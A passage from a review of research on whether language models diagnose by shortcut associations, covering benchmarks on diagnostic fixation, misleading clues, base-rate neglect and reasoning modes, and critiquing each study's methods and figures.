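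Chen and colleagues' best evidence against such doubts is a review of 1,500 of the pairs by four board-certified physicians, each with more than eight years of experience. The physicians answered seven yes-or-no questions about each pair, including whether both cases were plausible, the decisive findings logical and the diagnoses appropriate. They agreed well with one another (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.79, where 1 is perfect agreement), and 96.1% of the pairs met the required standard. Badly made pairs can therefore explain at most a small part of the failures.

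However, approving a diagnosis is easier than reaching it, and the review does not show how well physicians would diagnose the changed cases without knowing the intended answer. If physicians also often said pneumothorax for the man with a past thrombosis, the model's answer would look reasonable. Until someone runs that comparison, GPT-5's 52% is best treated as an upper limit on how often it wrongly repeated a diagnosis in these pairs.

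The same two explanations could account for the differences between diseases. Pairs involving pneumonia or pericarditis (inflammation of the sac around the heart) had high trap rates in almost every model. Chen and colleagues attribute this to misleading correlations in the training data, but they did not measure those correlations. The rates may also be high because the unchanged evidence in these pairs favours the original diagnosis more strongly than in other pairs.

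### MamaBench

*MamaBench* (Adewuyi, Sotome and colleagues, 2026) avoided some of these problems by having clinicians write every case. It has 217 pairs of cases on the health of mothers and children, with 371 different diagnoses. A team of three, covering obstetrics, gynaecology and paediatrics, wrote the cases as patients or parents might tell them. One begins with a ten-day-old baby who was delivered by a traditional birth attendant and refuses to eat. The team then made another diagnosis correct by changing as few details as possible, such as a symptom, its severity or timing, a risk factor or an accompanying illness.

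These are the results for the five models that worked without reference documents:

| Model | Baseline accuracy | Robust accuracy | Trap rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5 | 54.8% | 27.2% | 50.4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 76.0% | 45.6% | 40.0% |
| Nemotron 120B | 72.4% | 47.0% | 35.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 82.0% | 60.8% | 25.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 77.4% | 57.6% | 25.6% |

In this table, the stronger models have lower trap rates, the opposite of what Chen and colleagues concluded. But the trap rate here counts any wrong answer to the changed case, whereas Chen and colleagues counted only a repeated first diagnosis. (Adewuyi and colleagues define "diagnostic fixation" as repeating the first diagnosis, but their trap rate formula is broader.) The difference between GPT-5's 51.9% and GPT-5.4's 25.6% therefore does not show that the problem halved. By the MamaBench rule, GPT-5's figure is 71%, and even that comparison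 mixes different diseases, authors and ways of choosing cases.

The figures are also imprecise because there are only 217 pairs. GPT-5.4 failed 43 of the 168 changed cases whose originals it had solved, so its true trap rate could plausibly be between about 19% and 32%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed 46 of 178, which is practically the same rate.

A high trap rate under the wider rule doesn't necessarily mean that the original diagnosis misled the model. If it did, models should do worse on changed cases when they solved the original than when they failed it. Adewuyi and colleagues publish the necessary counts for GPT-4o with ordinary retrieval of reference documents. It solved 94 of 155 changed cases (61%) when it had solved the original and 36 of 62 (58%) when it had not. The original diagnosis could still have misled the model, because a model that solves one case in a pair probably knows the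 subject better, and this could mask the harm. But ordinary difficulty explains many of the failures just as well.

The scoring adds some uncertainty, because a model could fail by naming the right disease at the wrong severity. Claude Opus 4.5 judged the answers, with instructions to accept different names for the same disease but require any detail that would change treatment. Still, Adewuyi and colleagues' breakdown of 113 baseline failures is consistent with models overlooking decisive details. The system had missed critical information in 48.7% of the failures and analysed the case too little in another 31.9%, while only 8.8% involved overthinking. As remedies, Adewuyi and colleagues propose evidence-anchored retrieval, and Chen and colleagues propose a reasoning system called ECR-Agent.

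A newer test, *MamaReason* (2026), also has 217 pairs, apparently the same ones. Its best clinical model, allowed limited reasoning, solved 82.9% of the original cases, 73.3% of the changed cases and both in 63.6% of pairs. These figures imply that it failed the changed case in 23% of the pairs where it had solved the original, and in 43% of the pairs where it hadn't. Some failures also look like near misses. For example, "physiological urinary frequency" counted as wrong because the reference diagnosis was "normal pregnancy".

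### Contradictory evidence in real patients

Rewriting a vignette always leaves some doubt about whether such a patient could exist. In *SUP-MIMIC*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead searched an American hospital's intensive-care records for real patients who contrast with each other. They gave each model up to 448 measurements and other facts from a patient's record and asked whether the patient had a particular disease, such as bacterial pneumonia.

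The paper uses two kinds of patient pair. In a divergence pair, the patients have similar findings but only one has the disease, so the model should answer yes for that patient and no for the other. In the paper's example, one patient has bacterial pneumonia, and GPT-4 wrongly gives a similar diagnosis to another patient whose antibody tests point to a flare of lupus, an autoimmune disease. In a convergence pair, the patients have very different findings but both have the disease, so both answers should be yes. Convergence pairs are closer to the problem of atypical presentations, because a model that recognises only the classic picture will miss the disease in at least one of the patients.

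To find such pairs, Yu and colleagues trained a separate program to rank measurements by how well they predicted each of 200 diseases, then compared patients on the top 20. A pair counted as similar if the two patients were closer together than three quarters of pairs with that disease, and as dissimilar if they were further apart than three quarters.

| Model | Both right, divergence pairs | Both right, convergence pairs |
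|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 36.6% | 29.9% |
| HuatuoGPT-o1-8B | 33.4% | 39.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 31.3% | 28.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30.0% | 32.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 20.4% | 22.1% |

Flipping a coin for each patient would get both patients in a pair right 25% of the time, so none of the 13 models did much better than chance, and some did worse. Much of this poor performance comes from a general tendency to answer no. GPT-4o recognised the disease in 50% of the patients who had it but ruled it out in 85% of those who did not. A model that always answered no would fail every pair of both kinds without relying on any association between findings and diseases.

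If GPT-4o's answers to the two patients were independent, with those error rates, it would get about 0.50 × 0.85, or 43%, of the divergence pairs right. It got 37%. A tendency to give similar patients the same answer would produce such a shortfall, but it is small. Yu and colleagues also found that lowering the confidence needed for a yes answer raised the share of ill patients GPT-4o recognised from 52% to 65%, which suggests that its judgments contained more information than the yes-or-no answers alone.

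Some divergence pairs may also lack a decisive finding. The models saw no doctors' notes or scans, and the correct answers came from the diagnosis codes in the hospital record. One question was whether a critically ill 85-year-old had degeneration of the neck vertebrae, which vital signs and blood tests can hardly reveal. Three physicians who took part in the study agreed that the data supplied were enough for reliable diagnosis, but they reviewed the selected measurements for only five of the 200 diseases. The paper gives no physician scores on the pairs.

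The published scores also appear inconsistent. For Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-14B, the share of convergence pairs in which the model diagnosed both patients correctly is higher than the share of individual patients it diagnosed correctly, which is impossible if both figures use the same pairs with equal weight. The study still supports the finding that models do badly when similar patients need different diagnoses, but its exact numbers may be unreliable.

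Yu and colleagues classified almost 129,000 wrong answers by the models' stated reasons. In the largest group, 34.0%, the model considered the clues separately but failed to combine them. In another 20.3%, it mentioned an important test result but neglected it in its decision. Chen and colleagues' underthinking category describes much the same behaviour.

### Counterfactuals written by models

Someone who knows why a diagnosis is correct should also know which finding would have to change for another diagnosis to be correct. *Beyond Accuracy* (Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi, 2026) tested this with 150 MedQA questions and six models, most of them fairly small. For each question, a model received a different answer option as its target. It had to find the smallest realistic change to the case that would make the target correct, rewrite the question with that change, and answer the new version.

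In one successful attempt, the question asked for the first dose of heparin, a drug against clotting, for a man who weighed 50 kg. The target was twice the correct dose. MedGemma 27B changed his weight to 100 kg, which doubles the dose. In a failed attempt, the question asked for the most specific microscopic finding in a man with signs of Crohn's disease. GPT-4o mini changed the patient to a woman, which is realistic but has no bearing on the answer, and the model's answer stayed the same.

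Of the 900 attempts, 228 succeeded. In 385 of the 672 failures, the change did not switch the model's answer to the target. In 175, the model changed too much. In 104, it restated the target answer instead of changing the facts, and the other 8 had formatting errors. MedGemma succeeded in 63.3% of its attempts. A version of DeepSeek-R1 that answered 81.6% of the original questions correctly succeeded in only 10.0%, slightly below GLM-4.7 Flash, which had a lower exam score.

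The gap between 81.6% and 10.0% suggests that choosing the right answer and knowing what would overturn it are partly separate abilities. However, some of the tasks may have been impossible, because the target was the first option that differed from the model's answer, and some wrong options can't be made correct by a small change to the patient. When a model's answer stays the same, it is also unclear whether the model wrote a useless change or failed to respond to a good one, and only the second would resemble the Einstellung effect.

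The plausibility judging was also weak. GPT-4o mini, one of the six models tested, assessed 837 of the 900 changes, and no clinician checked any of them. Purkayastha and colleagues acknowledge this and present their method as a screening tool.

### Newer models and findings that arrive one by one

The published MedEinst results only cover models up to 2025, and none seem to have appeared yet for the leading models of late 2026. Some studies from 2026 test newer models in a related way by revealing a case step by step and observing how the diagnosis changes.

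*Do LLMs Value the Right Evidence?* (Feng, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models, including Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, on 1,050 published case reports. The models saw one finding at a time and could wait or choose among ten diagnoses. In 318 cases, the researchers added a finding that supported a wrong diagnosis either weakly or strongly. The strong version reduced final accuracy by up to 26.7 percentage points compared with the weak one.

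A misleading finding should have some effect early on, when several diagnoses are still possible. Feng and colleagues therefore also inserted it after the point at which, according to three other models, the evidence had ruled out every diagnosis but the correct one. Even then, the strong version made the correct diagnosis less likely to rank first at the end. This resembles the MedEinst failures, in that suggestive findings reduced the influence of decisive ones. Without the added findings, the models did better. Those that had not yet answered when the evidence became sufficient gave the correct diagnosis an average probability of 70% to 86%.

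Explicit signs of fixation seem less common in ordinary reasoning. *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (2026) covers 17 models whose full reasoning was available. Annotators found errors in 89 of 1,008 evaluations (8.8%), with rates ranging from 1.7% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 26.7% for Qwen3 Next 80B. The most frequent cognitive bias was anchoring, or holding on to an early impression. These rates can't be compared with a trap rate, because they include only flaws that annotators could see in the reasoning, and a model can repeat a wrong diagnosis without a visible flaw.

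The best evidence that models can respond to a decisive finding comes from *From Hindsight to Foresight* (Ling, 2026). The main experiments used DeepSeek V3.2 and cases that it could diagnose correctly when it saw all the information at once. When it had to request the information piece by piece, it often missed the most useful facts and gave a wrong diagnosis. Ling then added one missing fact and asked again. Adding the fact that the model had ranked as most useful after seeing the whole case corrected the diagnosis more often than adding another fact from the same case, by 38.8 percentage points. For the fact it had ranked third, the difference was 10.3 points.

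A single finding can overturn a wrong diagnosis, and some errors in practice may come from never asking about that finding. But Ling's test was easier than a MedEinst pair. The model had already identified the decisive facts as important, and the cases were ones it was known to be able to solve. Each diagnosis also came from a fresh request, so no earlier answer could influence it. The main comparison covers only 33 cases, which had not been edited to make most of the remaining details point to a different disease.

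## Do models follow how common a disease is, or the most striking clue?

A model that always chose the most common disease fitting the main complaint would often be right, but it would miss rare illnesses and many atypical presentations. Models also make the opposite error, giving too much weight to a striking detail and too little to how common each possible disease is. This is called base-rate neglect, and psychologists first studied it in people.

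Breast cancer screening is the usual illustration, and *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) gives typical numbers. About 1% of screened women have cancer. The mammogram detects 80% of cancers and wrongly flags 10% of healthy women. Among 10,000 women, 80 of the 100 with cancer test positive, but so do 990 of the 9,900 without it. Only about 7% of women who test positive have cancer, yet physicians asked for this probability often answer 80%.

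### One added detail

Nadkarni and Omar, in *Contextual Cue Susceptibility in Clinical AI* (2026), looked for a similar error in language models. Their team at Mount Sinai in New York wrote 100 "case families", each containing two versions of a short vignette that differ in one detail, such as a trip, an occupation or an illness in the family.

One question has two versions. In the first, a 22-year-old man has had a fever, a cough and aching muscles for five days, and the most probable diagnosis is an upper respiratory tract infection. The other version adds that he returned from Nigeria about a week ago. According to the answer key, the respiratory infection is still the most probable diagnosis, and malaria is the "lure", a plausible but less probable disease that the added detail suggests. In both versions, the model is told to choose the single most probable diagnosis from the same four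 options: the correct diagnosis, the lure and two other plausible diseases.

Twenty-two models answered all 100 families, including a frontier group of Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The 47 clinician participants were mostly doctors, with eight medical students among them. Each answered 24 vignettes, half of them with the added detail, drawn from 21 of the families. These are the results for those 21:

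| | Lure chosen, no detail | Lure chosen, with detail | Correct, no detail | Correct, with detail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 2.0% | 27.8% | 86.3% | 54.6% |
| All models | 1.4% | 84.9% | 90.9% | 12.4% |
| Three frontier models | 0.1% | 59.4% | 99.1% | 39.0% |

The models were slightly more accurate than the clinicians when the detail was left out. When it was included, every model chose the lure more often than the clinicians did, with rates ranging from 53.6% for GPT-5.5 to 100% for Google's small Gemma 4 26B. As a group, the models chose the lure more often than the clinicians in each of the 21 families, so a few badly written cases can't explain the difference.

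Among the clinicians, family doctors chose the lure in only 4.9% of cases with the detail, compared with 28.9% for internists. But only 12 family doctors took part, and results also differed widely between countries, so the gap may not be due to family doctors' daily experience with ordinary infections.

The researchers switched off reasoning in all the models because many of them have no separate reasoning mode. The results therefore show the models' more or less immediate answers. The clinicians also answered quickly, with median times between 7 and 14 seconds. Neither group's results are a good guide to what it would do with a real patient and more time.

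The size of the gap is also less certain than it might seem from the thousands of responses. Each model answered the same vignettes repeatedly, with settings meant to keep its output consistent, so many responses are nearly identical. The researchers estimated the uncertainty by resampling the clinicians and models but not the cases, so their interval for the extra effect of the detail on models, 50 to 65 percentage points, doesn't fully account for how much the results might change with another 21 cases.

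### Three instructions

The models also answered all 100 families under two other instructions. One told them to consider above all how common each disease is and how well it fits the whole case, and not to let a vivid detail settle the answer unless it made a real difference to the probabilities. The other told them to be risk-averse and avoid missing rare or serious diseases. The frontier models responded strongly to both:

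| Instruction | Lure chosen, no detail | Lure chosen, with detail | Correct, no detail | Correct, with detail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the most probable diagnosis | 22.6% | 50.7% | 65.2% | 44.7% |
| Weigh base rates | 15.9% | 25.6% | 72.8% | 68.5% |
| Avoid missing serious disease | 42.2% | 73.5% | 42.7% | 23.5% |

The base-rate instruction halved the lure rate, so the models must have had some of the knowledge they needed but did not use it by default. With the instruction, Claude Opus 4.8 was right in 75% of cases both with and without the detail. It still chose the lure somewhat more often when the detail was included (20.0%, against 13.8%), but it made fewer errors of other kinds.

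However, the instruction nearly described the trap. It listed travel, animal exposure, family history and occupation as details to distrust, and the cases used the same kinds of detail. The lure was not meant to be the right answer in any of the final cases, so a model could only gain by discounting the detail. The same instruction might do harm where one fact from the patient's history should change the diagnosis, as the past thrombosis was meant to in MedEinst. A fair test would include both kinds of case.

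More general warnings can fail. *CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested three older models on judgment tasks, including base-rate problems, anchoring and sunk costs. Instructions meant to reduce bias lowered accuracy by 4.4%. The tasks weren't specifically medical, and the main results combine the different kinds of judgment error.

### Why the full set looks different

Without the detail, the frontier models were right 99.1% of the time in the 21 matched families, but only 65.2% of the time across all 100. Subtracting the matched families from the totals gives approximate figures for the other 79. In those, the models were right about 56% of the time without the detail and 46% with it. They chose the lure about 29% of the time without it and 48% with it.

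The detail raised the lure rate by 59 percentage points in the matched families but by about 20 in the other 79. In those 79, the rate for the study's main panel of 20 models rose by about 21 points, from 29% to 50%. The frontier models' advantage over the others therefore comes almost entirely from the matched cases.

The 79 families may be harder, or some of their answer keys may be debatable. When a strong model chooses the "less probable" diagnosis in more than a quarter of cases even without an added misleading detail, the two diagnoses may be close in probability. Physicians on the study team checked all the cases against prevalence data and guidelines, but the independent clinicians' 86.3% agreement with the key applies only to the 21 matched families. The 20-point effect in the 79 families is a better guide to the whole set. The matched families show how large the effect can be when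 the original case is clear.

### Is malaria really less probable?

A trip to Nigeria is a vivid detail, but it also changes the base rate, because malaria is much more common among people who have recently traveled there. CDC's *Post-Travel Evaluation of the Ill Traveler* advises doctors to ask for a detailed itinerary, since malaria can be present in one part of a country and absent from another.

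In *Regional Variation in Travel-related Illness acquired in Africa, March 1997–May 2011*, 69.4% of the 2,607 patients who had returned from West Africa with a febrile illness had malaria. They were seen at clinics in GeoSentinel, an international network that specialises in travel medicine. Across all regions of the world, 21% of the network's feverish travellers had malaria and 14% had a fever with a respiratory illness, according to *Fever in returned travelers*.

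The young man's cough makes a respiratory infection more likely. But suppose that his chance of malaria before considering the cough is 69%, as in the West African clinics, and that all the remaining patients have respiratory infections. Malaria then starts out about 2.3 times as likely as a respiratory infection. The answer key is right only if his cough and other findings are more than 2.3 times as common in respiratory infections as in malaria, which is quite possible but not obvious.

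Specialist clinics probably see more malaria than ordinary ones, because people with a cold seldom go there. *Imported diseases in travellers presenting to the emergency department* covers a more ordinary setting, a Belgian hospital between 2017 and 2020. Of 253 patients tested for malaria after staying in a country where it occurs, 15.8% had it and 5.1% had influenza. About two thirds had been in sub-Saharan Africa. Even this group leaves out travellers whose doctors saw no reason to test them, so malaria's share among all travellers with cough and fever would be lower. The answer key is defensible for a general clinic, but a well-informed doctor could disagree with it.

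Nadkarni and Omar argue that their comparison does not depend on how common a disease is in any particular setting, because each pair differs only in the detail. This is true of how far the answers move, but not of whether the movement is a mistake. A good reasoner should think malaria more likely after learning of the trip to Nigeria, so judging the movement requires knowing how likely malaria is after such a trip.

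Multiple-choice answers don't show how much a clue changes a model's probability estimate. A model that raises its estimate for malaria from 2% to 45% still answers correctly, while one that raises it to 55% gets the case wrong. The clinicians, given the same cases and options, chose the lure far less often, which suggests that the models overreacted. But we can't tell from a lure rate of 59% whether the models misjudged the probabilities badly or only slightly.

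### Most probable and must-not-miss diagnoses

The most probable diagnosis often differs from the one a doctor most needs to rule out. In the Belgian hospital, about five out of six malaria tests were negative, but the testing was sensible because malaria can kill an untreated patient and the blood test is cheap. A doctor can reasonably write "probably viral" in the notes and still order the test.

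The decision depends on the costs as well as the probability. If p is the chance of malaria, h the harm that a prompt diagnosis would prevent and c the cost of the test, testing makes sense when

p × h > c, or p > c / h

If missing a case is 100 times as bad as doing an unnecessary test, the doctor should test whenever the chance of malaria exceeds 1%. A test result can also change which diagnosis is most probable. In the Belgian study, a low platelet count was about six times as common in patients with malaria as in the others (a likelihood ratio of 6.03). A low count therefore raises a patient's probability of malaria from 15.8% to about 53%.

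A model might therefore name malaria as a precaution, even though the question asked for the most probable disease. The clinicians' stated reasons give little support to this explanation. When they chose the lure with the detail present, they cited ruling out a serious diagnosis in only 2 of 157 cases. They said they had anchored on a detail of the case in 96 and had judged the lure most probable in 52.

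Nadkarni and Omar found similar evidence for the models when they searched samples of 500 model explanations for language about risk. In cases with the added detail, such language appeared in 2.6% of explanations under the neutral instruction and 31.4% under the instruction to avoid missing serious disease. The explanations could evidently mention risk when it was guiding the models, but they seldom did so by default. Still, an explanation is not a reliable record of how a model reached its answer, particularly when the model could not reason beforehand.

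A better check would be to ask two separate questions, as Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) did in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*. They asked models for the probability of a diagnosis and, in a separate conversation, for a decision about the same patient. They then tested whether the decisions fitted the probabilities, without assuming how heavily the models weighted each possible mistake.

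Two conditions have to hold. If the stated probability contains everything the model knows about the diagnosis, its decision should give no further information about whether the patient has the disease:

I(A; θ | p) = 0

Here A is the decision, θ is whether the patient has the disease, p is the stated probability, and I measures how much A reveals about θ once p is known. As p rises, the decisions should also shift consistently towards actions suited to the disease. Yamin and colleagues tested models on simplified diagnosis tasks from four areas of medicine. They found that the models' decisions contained some information missing from their stated probabilities, but only a little for the strongest models.

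This makes the method promising for the traveller's case. If a model puts malaria at 10% and recommends a blood test, its answer is reasonably cautious. A model that puts malaria at 80% probably gives the clue too much weight. Multiple-choice scoring marks both models wrong if they pick malaria.

Models may also react too strongly to bad news in general. Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment*, gave a model real intensive-care records and its own earlier estimate of the patient's risk of needing a ventilator. They changed the breathing measurements for better or worse. Strongly worsening measurements raised the estimate by 45 percentage points on average, while equally strong improvement lowered it by 26. The difference remained after they adjusted for how much room each estimate had to rise or fall, though it reversed slightly for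 subtle changes.

The main model in that study, Qwen3-8B, is small and predicted ventilation hardly better than chance, so the result may not apply to frontier models. But the study included a control that the published design of the Mount Sinai study lacks. Adding neutral information did not change the estimates at all, so it is not the case that any extra text would have changed them.

### Base rates as numbers

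In the Mount Sinai cases, a model has to recall how common each disease is. Other researchers have stated the base rate in the prompt and varied it. Li and Rui (2024) used an adaptation of a classic psychology problem in *Dual Traits in Probabilistic Reasoning of Large Language Models*. The prompt described 100 professors, 75 in computer science and 25 in the humanities, or the reverse. The model read a description of one of them, Jason, and had to give the probability that he was a computer scientist.

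If B is the share of computer scientists and D is how strongly the description favours computer science, Bayes' rule gives the odds as

odds = B / (1 − B) × D

With 75 computer scientists, the odds are 3 × D, and with 25 they are D / 3. The first figure is nine times the second, whatever the description contains. Li and Rui could therefore test whether a model used the base rate without deciding how informative the description was. These are the ratios they found:

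| | Bland description | Typical computer scientist | Typical humanities professor |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9 | 1.25 | 1.04 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 8.86 | 1.68 | 1.29 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 6.36 | 2.58 | 1.28 |
| People in earlier studies (should be 5.44) | 2.25 | 2.02 | 1.99 |

GPT-4o used the base rate perfectly when the description was bland. When the description fitted a stereotype, the model almost ignored the base rate, putting Jason's chance of being a computer scientist at 78% in one group and 74% in the other. People used the base rate too little even with the bland description, but a stereotype did not make them much worse, so in that case they used it more than GPT-4o did.

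A small change in wording could remove the error. When Li and Rui asked models to "compute" the probability instead of "indicate" it, the models could switch to working through Bayes' rule. This helped less when a model had to supply the base rates itself. In another task, about the fields graduate students choose, GPT-4o put the share in one field at 2% to 4% when asked directly, but used figures between 10% and 30% when working out a probability for a particular student.

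*Cognitive biases and artificial intelligence* (Wang and Redelmeier, 2024) used clinical vignettes to test a model for ten biases in medical recommendations. The model generally showed human-like biases, but not base-rate neglect. It allowed for false positives in 94% of answers to one version of a question about a positive viral screening test and 93% of answers to the other. For hindsight bias, by contrast, the difference was 85% to 0%.

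Textbooks are full of solved probability problems about screening tests, but a case about a patient who mentions a trip to Nigeria isn't written as a probability problem. The two studies' results are compatible if models use base rates when a question looks like a textbook exercise and rely on resemblance when it looks like a story. Both studies tested only models from 2024 or earlier, so they can't show whether current models still do this.

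### Errors towards common diseases

In some recent tests, models gave too much weight to common diseases. *Deductive Constraint Satisfaction vs. Prevalence Priors* (2026) introduces DiagRare, a set of 696 vignettes that list which findings a patient has and lacks, covering 58 diseases. The weakest of five models got 476 vignettes wrong. In 278 of them it gave the same common diagnosis, although the patients had 45 different diseases. Claude Sonnet 4.6 included the right rare disease in its top three answers 99.7% of the time but ranked it first only 86.3% of the time.

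Listing more findings that the patient lacked raised Claude's accuracy from 84.5% to 97.0%, which is reasonable because an absent finding can rule out a common competing diagnosis. Listing more findings that were present lowered its accuracy, which is harder to justify. This is possibly because each extra finding is also linked to other diseases, and these links accumulate.

*MoBayes* (2026) also compared rare and common diseases, using the 49 diseases in DDXPlus, the collection behind MedEinst. GPT-5.4 alone did much worse on the rarest third than on common diseases. When a language model only handled the conversation and a separate program calculated the probabilities, performance was nearly the same for both groups. The paper attributes GPT-5.4's weaker performance on rare diseases to a bias toward diseases that appear more often in medical text.

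As with relapsing polychondritis, lower accuracy on rare diseases is not necessarily a sign of bias, because their low base rate makes them less likely diagnoses. The program in *MoBayes* ignored how common each disease is, which helps on a test with many rare cases but would cause false alarms in an ordinary clinic. On DiagRare, the weakest model gave patients with 45 different diseases the same diagnosis, which is much clearer evidence of a fault.

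### One link, two kinds of error

A strong link from a clue to a disease could make a model neglect both base rates and atypical presentations. Suppose a model ignores base rates and scores each disease by adding up the strength of its links to the details in a vignette. The woman having a heart attack without chest pain lacks the symptom most strongly linked to heart attacks, so a heart attack scores too low. The traveller's fever, cough and aching muscles are each weakly linked to dozens of diseases, but "Nigeria" together with "fever" is strongly linked to malaria, so malaria scores too high.

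Training text could easily create such a link. People write about fever after a trip to Nigeria mostly when malaria is the concern, and rarely when the traveller has only a cold. The co-occurrence counts that Jia, Pu and colleagues used in place of patient data would presumably favour malaria for the same reason. *Comparative Error Analysis of GPT-5.2 Reasoning Modes* illustrates the problem with the example of a young woman who has a mobile breast lump. A model may choose breast cancer, which is heavily discussed, although a harmless fibroadenoma is far more common at that age.

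Models also exaggerate real differences in disease frequency between groups when they write cases themselves. In *Evaluating the Potential of Reasoning Large Language Models*, Sorich and colleagues (2026) had o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 write 36,000 vignettes about American patients with 18 conditions. For the typical condition, the share of Black patients exceeded the published figure by 44 percentage points for o3-mini and 31 for DeepSeek-R1. Both models also overrepresented the more commonly affected gender. In a sample of its reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 described a disease as "more prevalent in" a group but gave no rates.

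The link explanation can also account for an apparent conflict with MedEinst, where models often gave too little weight to one fact from the patient's history. The man with a past thrombosis had several other features strongly linked to a collapsed lung, whereas the traveller's other symptoms suggested no particular disease. If this is right, an added detail should mislead models less when the rest of the vignette contains a hallmark of the correct diagnosis. The tendency to answer "no" in SUP-MIMIC may also fit this explanation, since hospital measurements contain few vivid clues, but that is more speculative.

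The way people write exam questions suggests a rival explanation. An examiner who mentions a trip to Nigeria usually wants the candidate to think of malaria. A model trained on many such questions may have learned that a lone unusual detail is there for a reason, which is a sound inference about exams but a poor one about patients. Researchers could test this by placing the trip among ten other details of the man's life, or by telling the model that a computer had picked the detail at random. Li and Rui's models still followed the stereotype after being told that Jason's description had been picked at random, which counts somewhat against this explanation.

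Changing the traveller's destination would show whether a model responds to the actual risk of malaria or to a broad association between Africa and malaria. CDC notes that malaria occurs in the northeast of South Africa's KwaZulu-Natal province but not in Cape Town. A model that uses the actual risk should raise the probability of malaria for a traveller to northeastern KwaZulu-Natal and leave it almost unchanged for one to Cape Town, while a model that relies on the association would raise it for both. To apply Li and Rui's odds test to a medical case, researchers would state how many feverish travellers at the clinic have malaria and then change that number.

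For models with public training text, researchers could also count how often each added detail appears near its lure. The lure rates should follow those counts more closely than they follow the real risk of disease. Another test would use patients who have the lure diseases but whose notes lack the usual clue, such as someone with malaria whose notes omit the trip but report a low platelet count and other signs of the disease. If one mechanism causes both errors, the diseases a model diagnoses too readily when the clue is present should be the ones it misses when the clue is absent.

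## Do larger, reasoning or medically trained models rely on shortcuts less?

Many of the models that followed a misleading clue or repeated an earlier diagnosis were small or old, or answered without reasoning first. Better models should make fewer of these errors. A larger model can store finer distinctions between diseases, a reasoning model can check its first answer against the rest of the case, and a model trained on more medical text should know more about unusual presentations.

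Most comparisons between models measure overall accuracy, however, and accuracy can rise without any change in how much a model relies on shortcuts.

### Reasoning models and the PrIME-LLM score

In *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks*, Rao, Esmail and colleagues (2026) gave 21 models 29 teaching cases from the MSD Manual, a medical reference work. Each case unfolds in stages, as the model picks out possible diagnoses, chooses tests, names a final diagnosis and plans treatment. The model also answers some miscellaneous questions. Medical students marked the responses.

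The study's main score, PrIME-LLM, combines accuracy in these five areas. Imagine five axes spreading out from a point at equal angles, with the model's accuracy in one area marked on each. Joining the marks gives a polygon, and the score is its area divided by the area for a perfect model. If the accuracies are a₁ to a₅ in order around the chart, this works out as

PrIME-LLM = (a₁a₂ + a₂a₃ + a₃a₄ + a₄a₅ + a₅a₁) / 5

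Rao and colleagues used an area as the score to reward balanced performance, but the formula roughly squares the average accuracy, so imbalance can barely lower the score. A model that is right 90% of the time in all five categories scores 0.81. One that is right 100% of the time in four categories and 50% in the fifth has the same average and scores 0.80.

Reasoning models scored 0.76 on average and the others 0.67. For models with equal accuracy in all five areas, those scores would correspond to accuracies of about 87% and 82%. In the paper's regression, reasoning models had an advantage of four percentage points per question, so the gap is smaller than the scores suggest.

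It is also unclear how much of the gap comes from reasoning. Rao and colleagues left reasoning off in every model where it was optional, so some of the "reasoning models" answered without it. The reasoning models were also generally newer. GPT-4.5, which the researchers did not class as a reasoning model, was in the top group with GPT-5 and Grok 4.

### Differential diagnoses and early narrowing

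The models did much better at the end of a case than at the beginning. According to Mass General Brigham's *AI Remains Lacking in Clinical Reasoning Abilities*, the press release from the hospital group behind the study, all of them reached a correct final diagnosis more than 90% of the time but failed to produce an appropriate differential diagnosis more than 80% of the time. (The paper is slightly more cautious, with failure rates for differentials "often exceeding 0.80".)

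Rao and colleagues conclude that models settle on a single answer too early, whereas doctors keep several possibilities open. A strong association could cause this. If a model immediately links breathlessness and sweating to a lung problem, it may never list a heart attack, and a doctor relying on its list may not order an ECG. In a textbook case the first idea is usually right, so settling on it early doesn't visibly harm the final diagnosis.

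But the failure rate is a poor measure of early narrowing. The questions ask the model to select every correct option, and a response fails if it misses one or includes a wrong one. Suppose a question has six options and a model judges each correctly 75% of the time, independently of the others. It will get all six right only about 18% of the time (0.75⁶) and fail the other 82%. A commentary on the website Peter Attia MD puts accuracy on differentials at around 75% when partly correct answers earn credit, which is far less alarming than a failure rate of 80%.

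A model also fails if it lists too many diseases, which is the opposite of narrowing too early. To support their explanation, Rao and colleagues would need to count how many errors were omissions and how many were additions. If final diagnosis questions have fewer correct options, they are easier to get fully right under this marking, so the format may explain part of the difference between the two stages.

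A model can give a good differential diagnosis and still rely on shortcuts, because associations work well for listing the diseases that go with breathlessness. It is harder to reorder the list when a new finding distinguishes between those diseases.

### Turning reasoning on and off

Some models can answer with or without reasoning, which makes a fairer comparison because everything else about the model stays the same. Merenda, Gómez-Pérez and Rigau (2026), in *Can LLMs Reason Like Doctors?*, tested several such models among a total of 77. Their tests included M-ARC, the 100 questions that Kim and colleagues wrote to provoke the Einstellung effect, and 100 MedQA questions chosen because most systems in an earlier study had failed them. These are the results for the five largest versions of Qwen3, a family of open models:

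| Model | M-ARC, reasoning off | M-ARC, reasoning on | Hard MedQA, reasoning off | Hard MedQA, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 30.0% | 24.3% | 14.3% | 21.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 36.3% | 24.0% | 18.0% | 17.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 49.0% | 35.7% | 18.0% | 29.3% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 44.0% | 31.0% | 26.3% | 27.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 52.7% | 45.0% | 21.0% | 30.3% |

Reasoning generally helped on the hard exam questions but lowered every model's score on M-ARC. The two smallest Qwen3 models also did worse on M-ARC with reasoning. Of the five DeepCogito models, three did worse with reasoning, one did slightly better and one stayed the same.

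One possible explanation is that reasoning gives these models more opportunity to construct a familiar account of the case from a familiar cue. Another is that 53 of the M-ARC questions include an option to seek more information, and a model may be less likely to choose it after reasoning towards a diagnosis. Counting how often each version chose that option would help distinguish between these explanations.

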